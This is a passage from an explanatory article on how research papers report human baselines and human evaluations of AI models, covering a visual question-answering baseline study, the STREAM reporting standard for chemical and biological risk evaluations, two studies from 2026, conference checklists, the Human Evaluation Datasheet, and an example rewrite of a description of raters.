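| Guided search | No set limit | Yes | 81.0% | 6 |

Human accuracy was 14 points higher under guided search than after a glimpse. The difference ranged from 7 points on one benchmark to 24 on RealWorldQA. Seven of the 20 models scored above the human baseline from the glimpse condition but below the one from guided search.

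That swing probably overstates the problem for published baselines, because few benchmark authors would show participants a picture for less than a tenth of a second. Between the two conditions without a set time limit, only one model went from beating people to trailing them, and its lead under free viewing was 0.1 points. The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people under every condition.

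A mismatch in answer format is a more realistic mistake, and it had a larger effect. On the 192 items that people answered in both formats, their accuracy under guided search was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original options. Eight models beat people when both had two options, and six did when both had the original options. Only two models would have beaten people if a paper had compared people choosing between two options with models choosing among the original ones.

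Kang and colleagues varied the procedure, but their online participants were all US residents on Prolific who were fluent in English. The experiment therefore can't measure how much a baseline would change if specialists replaced crowd workers, as they did in some of the experiments on rating text. The researchers also rejected 33 people who took longer than 140 minutes, which may have removed some unusually careful participants along with the distracted ones.

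The researchers also compared which items people and models got wrong. Models that process the picture and the question separately tended to fail on the same items as people who had only glimpsed the picture, but their low accuracy alone would predict roughly that much overlap. The stronger models, which process the two together, shared more errors with people who had unlimited time to look, and accuracy didn't fully explain this overlap. The evidence about any single model is weak because each item had only four to nine answers per condition.

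A model can't easily replace the missing people either. The researchers asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under each condition. The predictions' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 for real people.

### A gap of 38 points on V*

Three of the ten benchmarks came with a single published human score, which Kang and colleagues set beside their own results.

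| Benchmark | Published human score | Glimpse | Free viewing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5 | 66.5 | 81.7 | 87.5 |
| MMVP | 95.7 | 65.1 | 75.2 | 82.5 |
| V* | 98.95 | 48.0 | 51.7 | 60.6 |

The two human scores for V*, a test of fine detail in large images, are 99% in the published figure and 61% in the guided-search figure. A model that scored 80% would be below people by the first figure and above them by the second. People who hadn't read the question first scored about as well as guessing.

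The researchers call the comparison approximate because the published score covers the whole benchmark in its original format, while theirs covers 96 items with two options each. Neither difference seems to explain the gap. Two options make guessing easier, which should have raised their participants' scores. And if people really get 98.95% of the benchmark right, they should score within a few points of that on a random sample of 96 items.

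The display is a more likely cause. Participants saw images between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, so the objects may have been too small to make out. Kang and colleagues suggest this explanation and say that a test with zooming would settle it. Only the V* report gives a screen resolution, but a reader would also need to know whether people could enlarge the image and how long they had.

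The researchers recommend guided search for future human baselines, with the same items, options and scoring for people and models. If a test depends on small details, they advise either letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display. Their list of details to report includes the number of people per item and how well those people agreed, but not their qualifications or how the researchers found them. That omission may be minor for questions about street scenes, but it would be serious for questions about virology.

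### What the STREAM standard asks for

AI companies publish reports on whether a new model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A comparison with human experts can be central to the answer. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how such reports should describe benchmark results. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria, and a report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Five concern baselines.

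| Criterion | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Their number and qualifications, including experts' fields and their education or experience | Also how the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics | Also the uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any difference between the people's test and the model's |
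| Testing conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | Also how the evaluators motivated people, how long a typical question took, and any problems |
| Reason for having no baseline | A brief reason | Supporting detail, such as an estimate of the cost |
| Alternative to a baseline | Another point of comparison, such as a stronger model's score | Also why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

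McCaslin and colleagues expect that most good reasons for omitting a human baseline will be that it is infeasible or uninformative. Cost, law or safety can make a baseline infeasible. It can be uninformative if the task is trivial for people or if weaker models already far outscore experts. Baselines will be uninformative more often as models improve.

A company's own report has to describe the people who set the human baseline, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark already does. Otherwise a company could copy a human score from an earlier paper and omit the description.

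A human baseline that is too low or too high can mislead a safety decision. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people with too little time or motivation will score too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. An unusually strong panel could be more harmful, because it could make a dangerous model look safely below expert level.

The baseline can also become the threshold for a decision. In one of the standard's invented examples, science undergraduates average 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and the company treats any lower score as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. A model that scored 55% would be cleared under this threshold, but it would need further testing if another group of undergraduates had averaged 50%.

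The standard covers only reporting, so a company could fully describe a badly chosen group of experts and still earn every point for the description, though readers could then see the problem.

### Two studies from 2026

Two 2026 studies that recruited people show how these criteria work. The standard was written for other kinds of reports, so a gap in either study does not violate it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted five tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The human baseline is the group of 76 participants who could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use both.

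*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. A model or a human expert designed the experiments, and a separate AI agent carried them out. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

| Detail | Hong and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 153, of whom 76 form the baseline | 24, at least two per task |
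| Qualifications | At most two weeks' practical experience in the main methods; tables of education and field | Research experience related to the task; examples of recent employers, such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford |
| Recruitment | Boston area, through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events | Not in the main text |
| Time allowed | 39 sessions of four hours | 40 hours of computing and 120 hours overall |
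| Resources | Lists of permitted and blocked websites | Internet access, a paid literature review beforehand, and no AI help with designing experiments |
| Payment | Hourly pay and a completion bonus, with no amounts in the main text | $119 an hour |

Hong and colleagues report that half of their "novice" participants came from biological fields and about another third from other sciences, technology or engineering. This detail matters because "novice" could suggest someone with no scientific background, and a reader worried about people without scientific training needs to know that the trial mostly tested people who had some.

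The main text says that all participants had to know enough English to follow written protocols, but not how many were native speakers. That number could affect how many people in either group succeeded, but it matters little for comparing the groups, because random assignment should have spread native speakers across both.

The baseline seemed to depend on who took part. In the internet-only group, people who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. A group recruited elsewhere might therefore have done better or worse without AI.

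A fully described baseline can still be imprecise. Only five of the 76 people in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%). With so few successes, the true internet-only rate for similar people could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. The researchers had planned for 18.8%, and they say the trial was too small to detect significant effects at the rates they observed.

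Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that the best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). How impressive this is depends on how skilled the experts were. The names of leading employers suggest skilled people, but the main text doesn't give their seniority or years of experience, and someone who recently worked at OpenAI could be an intern or a team leader.

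The baseline is the best expert attempt instead of the average, so adding experts tends to raise it, whereas it would only make an average more precise. If experts' results on a task followed a bell curve, the best of two would on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16. Readers therefore can't tell from "at least two per task" how demanding the baseline is. They would also need to know how much the experts' results varied on the same task, which the main text doesn't report.

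Using the best attempt favours the people, since each model's figure averages six runs per task. The time limit may have favoured the models if the 120 hours kept running while an expert slept, which the main text doesn't specify. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, nearly all of it for labour, which at $119 an hour implies roughly 75 hours of paid work. Few people could work that much in five days, so the clock probably stopped overnight, but the main text should state this.

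Some of the study's findings depend much less on who the experts were. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the experts had been twice as efficient, every model's figure would have been roughly halved and the doubling time would have stayed about the same. But Opus 5.5 would have been only slightly ahead of the experts, and models would have overtaken them about three months later.

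The researchers acknowledge that their measure depends on the skill of their experts. They also disclose that in one follow-up test they hid the scoring method from the models but compared them with experts who had been able to see their scores. STREAM asks evaluators to report this kind of difference, which here means that the models' lower results in that test understate how they compare with people.

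### Baselines meant only to show that a task is solvable

Benchmark developers can reply that they never meant to measure human ability. Kang and colleagues make this defense for the three benchmarks with published scores, saying the developers only wanted to show that people could do the tasks. A benchmark full of blurred pictures or wrong answer keys would be useless, and a high human score is good evidence against those flaws.

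This weaker claim doesn't require knowing whether the people were typical, because a task is solvable if anyone can solve it. The low V* scores in the HumanVQA experiment don't refute the claim, because people who could zoom in might have found objects that the participants couldn't see.

If five people guess on a question with two options, the chance that at least one of them is right is 97%, so a paper should report how many people tried each item and how many got it right. It should also say whether any of these people wrote the questions or had seen the answers, since someone who wrote a picture puzzle can "solve" it even if nobody else can. Finally, it should describe what people could see and use. If they had to enlarge an image to find the answer, the task may be impossible for a model that receives only a shrunken copy.

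The humans' expertise matters if only specialists could do the task. "Two radiologists answered 95% of these questions" shows that the questions can be answered, but a reader who sees only "humans: 95%" may conclude that the model fails at something anyone can do. This misreading becomes more likely when later papers copy the figure into a row labelled "human" beside their own models' scores. Adding "two radiologists, full-size images, no time limit" to the label would prevent most of the confusion.

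## Checklists, datasheets and whether they work

Many of the missing details would each take only a sentence to report, so conferences and researchers have tried using forms to prompt authors for them. Conference checklists mainly concern how researchers treat participants. Datasheets record what someone else would need to know to judge or repeat the study.

### What the conference checklists cover

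Authors who submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL conferences, complete the Responsible NLP Research checklist. Five of its questions are about human annotators and participants.

| Question | What the paper should report | What the guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | "the full text of instructions given to participants", including screenshots and warnings of any risks | The text can go in supplementary material |
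| D2 | How the authors recruited and paid participants, and whether the pay was adequate for people like them | Name the platform, give students' level and field, and give the amount paid |
| D3 | "whether and how consent was obtained" | For example, whether the instructions explained how the researchers would use the data |
| D4 | Whether an ethics board approved the study or exempted it | Leave out the institution's name until after review |
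| D5 | "basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotator population" | Mention any legally protected information, and whether people described themselves |

None of these questions covers the number of raters, their training, their native language or how many ratings each item received. Expertise comes up only through a student's field of study. D5 refers to annotators who are "the source of the data", so authors could reasonably decide that it doesn't apply to people who only rated a model's outputs. ACL's separate ethics advice recommends reporting annotators' expertise or education and the languages they speak, but authors don't have to answer a question about either.

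Recent versions of the checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, include two questions about human participants. The first covers the full instructions given to participants, screenshots and pay. The second covers risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and ethics approval. A paper could meet both requirements without reporting how many raters took part or describing them.

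ACL authors who answer "yes" to a checklist question must give the section that contains the information. Those who answer "no" must give a reason or supply what is missing, and a "no" alone is not grounds for rejection. An author can write "No, the raters had no written instructions", which tells readers that the instructions never existed. From EMNLP 2025 onwards, ACL conferences publish the completed checklist as an appendix to the paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

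Checking the answers falls mainly to reviewers. ACL Rolling Review asks them to flag inappropriate answers. Since December 2024, the worst cases (such as answering "yes" to everything, including questions that don't apply) can lead to rejection without a full review. Reviewers can excuse honest slips, such as a wrong section number. Under the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, an incomplete or incorrect checklist does not justify a full ethics review.

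Authors may put the instructions they gave raters in an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read, so a checklist answer of "yes, Appendix C" could pass without anyone opening Appendix C. Under NeurIPS's guidelines, a paper without a checklist is automatically rejected, but that rule only ensures that authors include one. Mei and colleagues write that authors complete such checklists without outside validation and that peer reviewers rarely audit the answers.

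### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Shimorina and Belz designed their 2021 datasheet to record a single human evaluation in a standard format. They revised it in 2022, and Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025. Each version has a group of questions about the raters.

| Detail | Version 1.0 (2021) | Version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Everyone who took part | Only people whose ratings count towards the results |
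| Type | One question with eight boxes to tick | Separate questions on expertise, payment, acquaintance with the authors, and authors as raters |
| Recruitment | Method, any gatekeepers, and the criteria for including or excluding people | Method and any gatekeepers |
| Training | Any training, practice or introductory explanation | The same |
| Other characteristics | Anything else known, such as location, education, age or gender, with numbers for each group | The same |

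The new definition of the number of raters removes an ambiguity. If 60 people took part and the researchers dropped 12, the answer is now 48. Elsewhere on the form, researchers describe their rules for dropping people, but the form has no question about how many they dropped.

Native language appears only as a checkbox under quality control, for studies that required native speakers. An empty box could mean that none of the raters were native speakers, or that all of them were but the study didn't require it. Authors can report the number of native speakers under "other characteristics", but they have to remember to do so.

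More surprisingly, neither version has a question about ratings per item or items per rater. A form that records 100 summaries and six raters could describe a study with 100 ratings or one with 600. A careful author might mention the total when explaining how the scores were averaged, but could complete the whole form without it.

Even so, the form is long. Version 2.0 has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each criterion, so an evaluation of fluency, accuracy and relevance requires 80 answers. The printed form for version 3.0 has 41 questions plus 21 per criterion, or 104 for the same evaluation. Many of the additions only split an old question into simpler parts, such as a contact person's name, affiliation and email address.

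Shimorina and Belz (2022) report in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* that everyone who took part in a 2021 shared task on repeating evaluations completed the first version of the datasheet, but that researchers completed it only three times outside that task. Users found most of it straightforward but a lot of work. Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that authors have little incentive to complete it, since it mainly helps later researchers, and expect many to avoid it unless a conference requires it. They planned a shorter version that would take half the effort.

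In the shared task, the form helped the organisers identify differences between original and repeated studies. Researchers who repeated a study could also use it to check that they had matched the original in detail. The people involved were already interested in reproducibility and had to use the form, so their experience doesn't show how much a datasheet would improve an ordinary paper.

### Preregistration and summary cards

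In a preregistration, researchers publish their plan before they collect any data. Most of the datasheet can be used this way, and *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects twenty questions from it for researchers to answer in advance. The questions cover the kind of raters, their background and their training, but not the number of raters.

A plan can reveal changes that the final paper doesn't mention. If the researchers planned for six raters and the paper reports five, a reader who has seen the plan knows to ask what happened to the sixth. This matters most for decisions that researchers could make after seeing the scores, such as dropping a rater who disliked the new system.

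But a plan can't fully describe raters who haven't been recruited yet. Researchers may require native speakers, for example, and then find that some volunteers aren't. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet once the design is final and updating it after the study if something unforeseen happened, such as a change in the number of raters. Readers need both versions to see what changed.

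Evaluation Disclosure Cards (EvalCards), proposed in 2025, are meant to give both practitioners and researchers a short, standard summary of a model's evaluations. They are easier to read than a datasheet with a hundred answers, but a short card that covers a whole model has little room to describe the raters behind each score.

### Whether the ACL checklist changed reporting

Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for an effect of the ACL checklist in their audit of tasks from 2018 to 2025. They used the reporting score described earlier, which is the share of applicable details that a paper gives for a task. Their method, an interrupted time-series analysis, fits one straight line to the years before a change and another to the years after it:

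score = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × after + b₃ × time × after

Here "after" is 0 for the years up to 2021 and 1 from 2022 onwards. If time counts from 2022, then b₁ is the yearly growth before the checklist, b₂ is the step in 2022, and b₃ is the change in yearly growth afterwards. Leaving out the last two terms extends the old line past 2022 and estimates what would have happened without the checklist.

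Suppose the score had been rising by 0.03 a year and stood at 0.40 in 2021 (invented numbers). On that trend, it would reach 0.43 in 2022 and 0.52 in 2025. If the new trend starts at 0.45 in 2022 and rises by 0.01 a year, the score is 0.02 above the old trend in 2022 but, at 0.48, 0.04 below it in 2025. The checklist would seem to have helped reporting at first and held it back later.

In the real data, scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, jumped modestly in 2022, and then grew more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

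The slower growth doesn't mean that the checklist did harm. The comparison assumes that reporting would otherwise have kept improving at the same pace, an assumption based on only four years of data. A score that can't exceed 1 has to level off eventually, and it may do so once most authors report the easy details. If growth was about to slow anyway, the extended line overestimates how much reporting would have improved without the checklist.

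The period before the checklist is also not a clean baseline. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* describes the ACL version as largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, which many of the same researchers may already have seen. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) introduced the new checklist for that month's deadline, but the organisers had already pointed authors to separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility. Conferences also adopted the new checklist at different times. Some of the checklist's effect could therefore have come before 2022 and become part of the trend that the analysis extends.

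The study has no comparison group either. All the papers come from venues in the network that adopted the checklist, so anything else that changed around 2022 could have caused the same pattern. LREC, a conference focused on datasets and other language resources, might have provided a rough comparison, but the researchers left it out because it has different reporting habits.

They did show that the changing mix of tasks can't be the whole reason scores levelled off. Evaluations of models became much more common after 2022, and papers tend to describe them less fully than dataset work, which could have pulled the average down. But scores levelled off at about the same time for both kinds of task.

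The three largest conferences also followed a similar trend. Scores at EMNLP were fairly high throughout, while those at ACL and especially NAACL started lower and caught up. After 2022, all three levelled off, with scores closer together than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have made reporting more uniform, although ACL and NAACL had been catching up before it was introduced.

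Another way to look for an effect is to compare details the checklist covers with details it doesn't. The table uses the before-and-after counts that Kunilovskaya and colleagues published.

| Detail | Does the ACL checklist cover it? | Reported in 2018–2021 | Reported in 2022–2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes | 20.1% | 39.8% | +19.7 |
| Payment, including unpaid work | Yes | 37.5% | 63.3% | +25.9 |
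| Where raters came from | Yes | 86.9% | 91.7% | +4.8 |
| Gender | Yes, in general terms | 1.0% | 8.3% | +7.2 |
| Number of raters | No | 49.5% | 68.4% | +18.9 |
| Items per rater | No | 16.4% | 25.2% | +8.8 |
| Language | No | 17.6% | 26.2% | +8.6 |
| Training | No | 12.9% | 21.0% | +8.1 |
| Ratings per item | No | 68.9% | 63.2% | −5.7 |

If the checklist had been the main cause, the gains should be concentrated in the details it covers. Reporting of payment did improve the most, but reporting of the number of raters rose almost as much as reporting of instructions. This suggests that reporting improved generally, with perhaps some extra effect of the checklist on reporting of payment.

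This comparison is also imperfect because a checklist might make authors more careful about everything, including details it doesn't mention. In addition, the share of tasks done by crowd workers fell from 47% in the earlier period to 25% in the later one. Researchers may never find out how many crowd workers took part, but they can easily count a few colleagues, so the shift away from crowd work could account for some of the improvement in reporting the number of raters.

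A conference could get much better evidence by requiring a random half of its authors to report the number of raters and describe their training, and then comparing the two groups' published papers.

### Objections to reporting more

The page limit is a weak excuse for leaving out the raters entirely, though authors often blame it. Neither the ACL nor the NeurIPS checklist counts towards the limit, and Belz and Thomson's online tool turns a completed datasheet into a formatted appendix. Because reviewers can skip appendices, the few details that readers need to interpret the result should still go in the main text.

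A more serious objection is that documentation takes time. Mei and colleagues accept that researchers quickly testing one model after another may reasonably put speed first, but they argue that any human evaluation needs a basic description and that authors should say what they sacrificed for speed. Belz and Thomson reply that the datasheet takes much less time with each use, and that scientific rigour matters more as AI becomes more influential.

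The reasonable amount of documentation depends on how much the paper relies on the ratings. A form with 104 questions is hard to justify for a quick check that supports a minor point, but makes more sense when the human evaluation is the main evidence that a system works, or when others will use the ratings to test model judges. A paragraph is reasonable in either case, and is easiest to write while the researchers still have the files. The ReproHum project found that, a few years later, some authors could no longer say how many people had taken part.

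Privacy limits what researchers should publish about individual raters. For socially sensitive subjects, Kunilovskaya and colleagues want the reported background to include political orientation, and European data protection law gives political opinions special protection. The datasheet has questions about whether such data was collected and how the researchers handled it. In a panel of three, even ordinary facts can identify someone. If a paper names its raters in the acknowledgements and reports that one is over sixty, the raters' colleagues will know who it is.

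Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce a description of raters from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. Fourteen people labelled 15,000 online comments for attacks, with three people labelling each comment. Haber and colleagues report that ten were women and four were men, eight were aged 18 to 29 and six were 30 to 39, and twelve were native or near-native speakers of Indonesian. They also report that some people declined to give their nationality or ethnicity.

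Haber and colleagues give separate totals for each characteristic, so readers can't tell, for example, how old the men were. This protects people better than fourteen individual profiles would, though imperfectly, because the paper also lists several ethnic or regional backgrounds that only one person had. There would be little reason to publish details like these for a task such as checking whether a summary matches an article.

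Privacy is rarely a reason to omit the other details. The number of raters, their training, their instructions and the number of ratings per item reveal almost nothing about any individual. Reporting that all six raters were native speakers can be safer than listing their countries, and more useful if the task is to judge fluency.

A more basic problem is that a completed form can be wrong. A datasheet would have repeated the false item counts and workloads from the ReproHum studies. If the checklist is published, readers can compare its answers with the paper, but they would need the original files to check whether the paper describes accurately what happened.

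Answers can also be true but too vague to use. "Raters received training" answers the datasheet's question about training but doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat it. The third-party test that Belz and colleagues suggest can catch this, especially if the person who fills in the form from the draft marks every guess. If that person writes "six raters?" and there were nine, the draft needs to state the number clearly.

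This test takes a person's time but requires no access to private data. A language model could do a first pass, as in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit. It may guess confidently where a colleague would ask, so authors should have it quote the sentence that supports each answer. Neither check can find an error that appears consistently throughout the paper.

### Rewriting a one-line description

The invented paper on news summaries had only this to say about its evaluation: "Human raters preferred our system, 3.9 to 3.6." A fuller version takes 107 words:

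> We recruited six final-year journalism students at our university by email and paid them €15 an hour to rate two systems' summaries of 50 randomly chosen news articles. None of the students was an author or knew one. All reported being native English speakers, and course records confirmed their field. After a 20-minute call and five practice summaries, each student rated both summaries of 25 articles for accuracy, from 1 (mostly false) to 5 (no errors), in random order and without knowing which system had written them. Each summary received three ratings, and we excluded none. The new system averaged 3.9 and the old one 3.6. Appendix A contains the instructions, and the individual ratings are online.

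Readers can check the numbers with the earlier rule for ratings, since 100 items × 3 ratings equals 6 students × 50 summaries. The description also shows that the same student always rated both summaries of an article, so differences in leniency between students can't explain the gap.

The rewrite drops the word "preferred" because the students scored each summary separately, and only for accuracy. It leaves out age and gender, which have no obvious bearing on whether a summary is accurate. It also makes the study's limits easier to see. Six students from one course are a small and unusual sample of newspaper readers, and readers can see that the study didn't measure which summaries the public would enjoy.

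Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph of about 160 words describing how they coded the papers in their own audit. It gives the number of coders, their education and experience, and the fact that they were also authors. It also mentions several weeks of training and points readers to the instructions and screenshots. The paragraph is shorter than many abstracts but provides far more detail than most papers do.

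However, its agreement figures don't match those in the paper's methods section. The gap in kappa (agreement corrected for chance) is small for the yes-or-no questions but much larger for the multiple-choice questions.

| Type of question | Methods section | Model paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 81% agreement, kappa 0.51 | 73% agreement, kappa 0.54 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 69% agreement, kappa 0.52 | Kappa 0.25 to 0.3 for all multiple-choice questions |
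| Multiple choice, several answers | 53% agreement, kappa 0.46 | The same range |

The 73% appears in the methods section, but as the level that all the coders reached after feedback during training. For multiple-choice questions, the paper labels the values in the methods section "fair" and the lower values in the model paragraph "moderate". On a widely used scale, the higher values would be "moderate" and the lower ones "fair". The model paragraph may come from an earlier draft, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

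The paragraph also dates the 284 papers to 2023 through 2025, but according to the methods section, the researchers drew the papers for manual coding only from 2024 and 2025. These mistakes don't change the audit's main findings, but a reader who relied on the paragraph would think the coders agreed much less on multiple-choice questions than the methods section reports.

The paragraph also omits how many people coded each paper, which is the equivalent of ratings per item and affects how much readers should trust an individual answer. Adding "one person coded each paper, and a lead author rechecked 105" would take eleven words.
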